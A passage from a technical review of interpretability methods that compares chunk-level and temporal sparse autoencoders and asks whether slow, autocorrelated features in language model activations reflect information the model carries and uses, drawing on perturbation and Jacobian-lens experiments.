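| Backtracking in reasoning detected after removal of cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | under 5% (both) |

A feature counted as high-level only if it responded to the same concept in at least six of ten strongly activating contexts and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain it.

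Cross-Chunk's lead in the retrieval test is unsurprising, because the task is to identify which two chunks come from the same document and the Cross-Chunk loss rewards exactly the information needed to do that. Mean-Chunk's result is more informative. Its loss involves no neighbour, yet it also beat the token-level SAEs at retrieval, so averaging helps by itself. Some of the advantage may still come from the format of the tests. In the first two, Wang and colleagues encoded every token with a token-level SAE and averaged the results, but gave a chunk-level SAE the kind of average it was trained on.

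A chunk-level code doesn't show where a concept occurs within a chunk of up to 512 tokens, and the chunk's activations contain no information from earlier in the document. Averaging also leaves fewer training examples, since a billion tokens make about 31 million chunks of 32 tokens or 2 million chunks of 512.

### One passage under each method

Suppose a model with three channels processes "Bees make honey" followed by "Do bees sleep", with one token per word. The topic adds 2 to channel 1 at every token. The statement adds 3 to channel 2 at its tokens, and the question adds 3 to channel 3 at its tokens. The activations are then $(2,3,0)$ at each of the first three tokens and $(2,0,3)$ at each of the last three.

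| Method | Topic | Sentence type |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE with one active entry | Merged with the sentence type, as "statement about bees" and "question about bees" | Same two features |
| Temporal Feature Analysis with equal attention | In the predictable part from the second token onwards | At "Do", the prediction is $(2,3,0)$ and the new part is $(0,-3,3)$ |
| Temporal SAE | A high-level feature, identical at all six tokens | Low-level features |
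| Persistent SAE | A slow feature, which need not be active at every token | Two fast features |
| Mean-Chunk SAE, one chunk | 2, correctly reconstructed | Blended into 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Cross-Chunk SAE, from first half to second | 2, correctly predicted | Predicted as 1.5 and 1.5 if the types of neighbouring chunks are unrelated |

The table shows the intended outcome for each method, which training may not reach. In the Temporal SAE, the loss terms conflict. If the high-level features encode only the topic, their reconstruction has a squared error of 9 at every token. If they also encode the sentence type, this error disappears, but the similarity between "honey" and "Do" falls from 1 to 4/13, or about 0.31. Which solution has the lower total loss depends on $\alpha$ and on the other passages in the batch. If those passages were all about bees, the topic would not help distinguish them, and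 the sentence type would be the more useful high-level feature.

In Temporal Feature Analysis, the new part at "Do" must both cancel the statement and add the question. Trained attention could avoid this by passing on only the topic from earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its topic counts as new.

### Discovered or imposed smoothness

Smoothness alone cannot show that a method has discovered slow features in the language model, because three of these designs favour smoothness directly. Temporal SAEs reward similar codes at neighbouring tokens, Temporal Feature Analysis averages over the past, and Cross-Chunk SAEs keep what two neighbouring passages share. Wang and colleagues found that Cross-Chunk features were active in both halves of a neighbouring pair more often than in pairs from different documents, and more so than the features of the other SAEs. The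 comparison with different documents rules out features that are active almost everywhere, but Cross-Chunk SAEs are still trained to find features that persist across chunks.

When Lubana and colleagues trained the predictable code alone, some event structure still appeared, but it was less clear and the paths through the text were less smooth. Attention to the past is therefore enough to produce part of the pattern, and training the predictable code together with the new code sharpens it. In the full model, the two codes also came to use largely separate parts of the shared dictionary, about 2,000 and 8,000 entries, although the loss did not require this. The division could reflect two kinds of content in the activations, or it could arise because one code is a dense average and the other is sparse.

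Persistent SAEs provide the best evidence that slow features are found in the activations rather than imposed by the method, since training could have made every feature fast. The distribution of $\lambda$ was similar across random initialisations and passage lengths. Adding the same kind of memory to an ordinary SAE after training worked less well, so the benefit depends on learning features and timescales together.

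Much of the benefit may come from information about which tokens belong to the same passage, rather than from their exact order. Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random one from up to 24 tokens earlier instead of its immediate neighbour. Accuracy fell by only 0.02 for the subject and rose by 0.11 for the question, but fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. Mean-Chunk SAEs ignore order within a chunk, because rearranging the stored activations does not change their average.

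Retraining persistent SAEs on shuffled stored activations could separate the two explanations. Features that remain slow after shuffling within each text would encode properties of the whole text. After shuffling across texts, every $\lambda$ should fall towards zero.

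## Statistical dependence and use by the model

When a feature stays active for fifty tokens, the activations at those tokens are similar along one direction. This doesn't show that the model carried anything from one token to the next, or that later computation uses the feature. Neither possibility can be tested by deleting persistent features from stored activations or by reassigning the matrices of a switching model, because neither procedure reruns the language model.

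### Four sources of correlation

Activations at two positions of a text about tax law could be correlated for any of these reasons:

| Source | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar words | "Refund" and "deduction" have similar embeddings | The correlation is already present at layer 0 |
| Shared topic, computed afresh | At each token, the model infers the topic again from the words | Editing the topic in one token's activation leaves later tokens unchanged |
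| Information copied forward | The model infers the topic at one token, and later tokens get it from there through attention | The same edit changes later tokens in higher layers |
| Common offset | Attention adds nearly the same vector to every token of the text | The correlation is about the same at every lag |

All four can operate at once. Inferring a topic from earlier words and copying a finished result both require attention, so the overlap between slow directions and attention outputs in Gemma 2 2B is compatible with either.

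In the synthetic language of Cagnetta and Acevedo, layer 3 encodes the variable that generates tokens 17 to 24 at position 24, where the span ends, and again at position 25. The model cannot have copied this encoding from position 24 to position 25, because layer-3 activations depend only on layer-2 activations, and layer 2 encodes variables of at most four tokens, as far as their regression shows. The model must have computed the variable a second time, probably from the same two four-token encodings that it used at position 24. It can copy the complete variable only from layer 4 upwards.

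### A model without attention

In a model with feed-forward blocks but no attention, each activation depends only on the current token, so the model cannot carry information between positions. Its activations are still autocorrelated because the text is autocorrelated. In the two-token language where each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, every layer that still distinguishes the two tokens has an autocorrelation of exactly $0.8^\tau$, whatever its weights.

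Autocorrelation can grow with depth in such a model. For example, a language might have two words about law and two about cooking. The topic stays the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95, and the two words of a topic are equally likely. If the four embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, only a third of their variance distinguishes the topics, so the layer-0 autocorrelation at lag $\tau \geq 1$ is $0.9^\tau/3$. A feed-forward block could remove the difference between the two words of each topic, which would triple the autocorrelation to $0.9^\tau$.

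The fact that autocorrelation grows with depth in pretrained models is therefore not enough to show that attention carries information over longer distances in deeper layers. The steps in the synthetic language are better evidence because they come at different lags from the drops in the token correlations. Without attention, the lags would typically be the same.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

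Economists and neuroscientists have standard measures of whether one series influences another. A series $y$ Granger-causes a series $x$ if the past of $y$ improves the prediction of $x$ beyond what the past of $x$ already achieves. With linear predictions, the usual measure is

$$G_{y\to x}=\ln\frac{\text{error variance given the past of }x}{\text{error variance given the pasts of }x\text{ and }y}.$$

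Transfer entropy drops the assumption of linearity. It is the information that the past of $y$ provides about the next value of $x$ when the past of $x$ is already known:

$$T_{y\to x}=I\big(x_{t+1};\,y_{\le t}\mid x_{\le t}\big).$$

If adding $y$ halves the error variance, $G$ is 0.69. For Gaussian series, the transfer entropy is half of $G$, which here is 0.35 nats, or half a bit.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) equates next-token prediction with Granger causal inference and treats the transformer as a time-varying, non-linear vector autoregression. This is a theoretical account of predicting tokens from earlier tokens, which are inputs to the prediction. But in a series of activations from one layer, the earlier values are not inputs to the later ones, which makes both measures hard to interpret.

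For example, suppose the tokens are independent values of 1 or −1. In layer 1, channel 1 contains the current token's value, and channel 2 contains the previous token's value, which attention copied from layer 0. Channel 1's past predicts channel 2 perfectly, and channel 2's own past doesn't help predict it, so the transfer entropy from channel 1 to channel 2 is one bit, the highest possible value. But overwriting channel 1 at position $t$ would not change channel 2 at position $t+1$, because both channels get the token from the layer below.

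When the analysis omits the layer below, transfer entropy indicates influence that doesn't exist. Conditioning on that layer as well doesn't solve the problem, because the layer determines every activation completely. Nothing remains to predict, so the transfer entropy is zero for every pair of channels.

Taking $y$ from the layer below and $x$ from the layer above matches the direction of computation. Transfer entropy can still miss real influence, because representations in a text are often redundant. If every activation encodes the language of the text, the past of $x$ already reveals the language, so $y$ adds nothing about it even if the model uses $y$ to compute $x$. At full numerical precision, a single activation may even identify the entire text before it, and then no other series can add information. The measured transfer entropy would then depend on how coarsely the researcher rounded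 the activations or how few directions they kept.

### Perturbation tests and integration windows

A perturbation test changes one token or activation, reruns the model and measures the differences at later positions. Changing a token captures its influence through every route, while a test on an activation is limited to the influence that passes through that activation.

Repeating the test at many distances gives an integration window, the range over which earlier tokens still affect an activation. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured these windows in 2023 by perturbing tokens, and found short windows with exponential decay in early layers and long windows with power-law decay in deeper ones. An exponential influence with a decay constant of 10 tokens shrinks about 8,000-fold between distances of 10 and 100 tokens, whereas an influence inversely proportional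 to distance shrinks tenfold. Window lengths in current models may differ from these 2023 measurements.

The model without attention has an integration window of one token at every layer, however slowly its autocorrelation decays. Integration windows therefore avoid the main weakness of autocorrelation, but they have other weaknesses. Replacing a token can make the text unusual, and the model may respond to that. If the model has the same information in two places, changing one may have no visible effect. A window also averages over texts and positions, so it can hide an influence that matters only in some of them.

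### How long concepts last

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combined a measure of persistence with many such interventions. They worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is the average effect of a small change in an activation on the last layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial x^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

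The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation, and then applying the model's output map to the result, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring token names a concept that the activation would make the model more likely to mention, now or later, on average over many contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues measured persistence by checking how often the top concept at one position was also the top concept at a nearby position, and compared this rate with the rate for the same readouts in shuffled order. Persistence was close to the shuffled baseline in early layers, rose sharply at about 38% of the model's depth, peaked in the middle layers, and fell back towards the baseline beyond about 92%. This comparison ranks the layers by persistence but does not give a timescale in tokens.

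The values decline at the end because the top concept there is usually the next token, which keeps changing. The low values in early layers are ambiguous because readouts in the first third of the model are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens cannot read what they contain.

How long a concept lasts also depends on the text, so a single decay rate cannot describe every case. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, each with its own category, words from a category appeared among the top 25 concepts at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any one comma, even counting all the middle layers.

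The category blocks don't show that the model carried the category forward. Each new animal name is evidence that the list is about animals, so a model without attention could produce the same pattern. Within the first few items of a single-category list, nearly all 80 words appeared among the top concepts, including words the model had not yet read. The readout therefore reflects the category more than memory of individual words.

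Another experiment does rule out similar words as the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", "orange" was the top concept in a range of layers. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. The copied sentence has nothing to do with fruit, so attention must have brought the information from the instruction. The experiment doesn't show whether the information came directly or through a copy at a token in between.

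A concept can also be active intermittently while the model is still using it. When the instruction combined a concept with an arithmetic problem, both usually appeared somewhere in the response but rarely at the same token. When one was among the top 10 concepts at a token, the other was too in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. Attention can retrieve earlier activations, so the model does not have to keep a concept active at every token between uses. A measure based on consecutive tokens would therefore record one continuing use of a concept as several short episodes.

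### Weighting by effect on the output

The autocorrelation of raw activations depends on the trace of the covariance matrix $C_{s,t}$, so each direction counts in proportion to its covariance. A statistic weighted by effect on the output would use

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(M\,C_{s,t}\,M^\top\big),$$

where the matrix $M$ maps an activation to its average effect on the output scores. Consider again a fast channel with variance 10 and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.1, and a slow channel with variance 1 and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9. The raw autocorrelation is 0.17. If the output responds ten times as strongly to the slow channel, that channel counts 100 times as much, and the weighted autocorrelation is $(1+90)/(10+100)\approx0.83$.

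Such differences between variance and influence occur in practice. The part of an activation that a small number of lens directions can express accounted for at most 10% of the variance, so a raw autocorrelation mostly measures the rest. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part made of 16 lens directions, with 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. Replacing the first part with another item's brought that item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder, scaled to the same size.

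Even an average effect on the output does not show that the model uses a concept in a particular text. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared among the top concepts about equally often in four different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the directions for Spanish and French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Results were similar across the eight passages they tested. The model relied on the concept to name an author but not to continue the passage, although the concept was present in both tasks.

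Conversely, the lens can miss information that the model uses. In eleven passages with a fixed line width, the model broke its lines at about the right place, so it evidently had the line length, but almost no numbers appeared among the lens's top concepts. Exchanging the directions for numbers in the forties and sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear among the top concepts, and the same exchange changed the answer.

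### Use and transport

Swapping the directions for two concepts can show that the model uses those concepts in its reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer the spider without naming it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer for the new concept in 70% of trials. But they edited every position at once, so these trials don't show that information moved between positions.

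In a different experiment, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for one concept, such as lightning, only at the tokens of the user's message. In most trials, the model named the concept in its reply, but the edit did not make it say the word before the point where it had to name the thought. The edited tokens therefore had a negligible influence at many positions and a strong one at the position where the question made them relevant, rather than an influence that simply faded with distance. An average integration window can miss this kind of influence.

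Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that carry these concepts. From the weights alone, they selected the 1% of heads in the middle layers that passed on lens directions most strongly and with the least mixing between them. They then set these heads' outputs to zero and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers:

| | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
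|---|---|---|
| Top 25 concepts that remain, in the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |

Removing the selected heads reduced reports of an implanted concept from 54% to 9% of trials, whereas removing random heads did not reduce them. This is good evidence that attention carries some of the concepts between positions. It doesn't show how much of their persistence depends on these heads, because the comparison covers which concepts remain at each position, not how long they last. Measuring persistence again with the heads removed would show this.

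Perturbing one direction can also affect the output by changing another direction. Gurnee and colleagues used a second set of prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. When they exchanged only the part of a concept's representation outside the lens directions, the answer changed in 28% of trials. When they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the original effect had therefore come from later layers rebuilding the new concept along the lens directions. An intervention on a slow direction would need the same kind of control to show that the model uses that direction itself.

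### Does correlation length predict response?

In physical systems at equilibrium, fluctuation–dissipation relations connect correlations in the undisturbed system to its response to a weak push. A simple case is the series $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\text{noise}$. Its autocorrelation at lag $\tau$ is $a^\tau$, and a push of size 1 leaves a displacement of $a^\tau$ after $\tau$ steps. We can therefore predict the response from the measured correlations without disturbing the series.

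Cagnetta and Acevedo ask whether something similar holds in transformers, for example whether layers with longer correlations also pass on perturbations over longer distances. They point out that transformer activations are not an equilibrium system, so there is no general reason to expect it. The simple relation clearly fails within a single layer, because changing $x_t$ has no effect on later activations in that layer. A useful comparison must involve changes to the tokens or to a lower layer.

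For changes to tokens, a linear example shows what the autocorrelation leaves out. Let $u_t$ be a property of token $t$ with variance 1 and autocorrelation $\rho(h)$ in the text, and let a layer compute $x_t=\sum_k r_k\,u_{t-k}$. The coefficient $r_k$ is the response to a change $k$ tokens earlier. The autocovariance of the activations at lag $\tau$ is

$$\sum_{k,l} r_k\,r_l\,\rho(\tau+k-l).$$

The autocorrelation of the activations depends on both the model's responses and the correlations in the text. If only $r_0$ is nonzero, it equals the autocorrelation of the text. If the tokens are independent, it depends only on the responses but does not determine them. For example, a layer that gives the current token weight 2 and the previous token weight 1 then has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.4, as does a layer with the weights reversed.

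In a nonlinear model, activations can be uncorrelated across positions even when an earlier token affects later activations. Suppose that the tokens are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that each activation after the first is the product of the current token and the first one, $x_t=u_t\,u_1$. These activations have zero autocorrelation at every lag, but changing the first token reverses all their signs. An averaged Jacobian would not show this influence either, because the derivative of $x_t$ with respect to $u_1$ is $u_t$, which averages to zero.

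Whether correlation length predicts response in trained language models is therefore an empirical question. The standard Jacobian lens cannot answer it because it averages over all later positions. A suitable measurement would average the size of the effect across texts separately for each lag, so that opposite signs don't cancel. Comparing layers would be a weak test, since correlation length and the reach of the response may both grow with depth for unrelated reasons. A more informative test would keep the layer fixed and change the text, for example by comparing real documents with sequences of sentences from different documents. If the correlations were shorter in the mixed sequences but the response to a changed token reached just as far, the correlation length would mainly describe the text.
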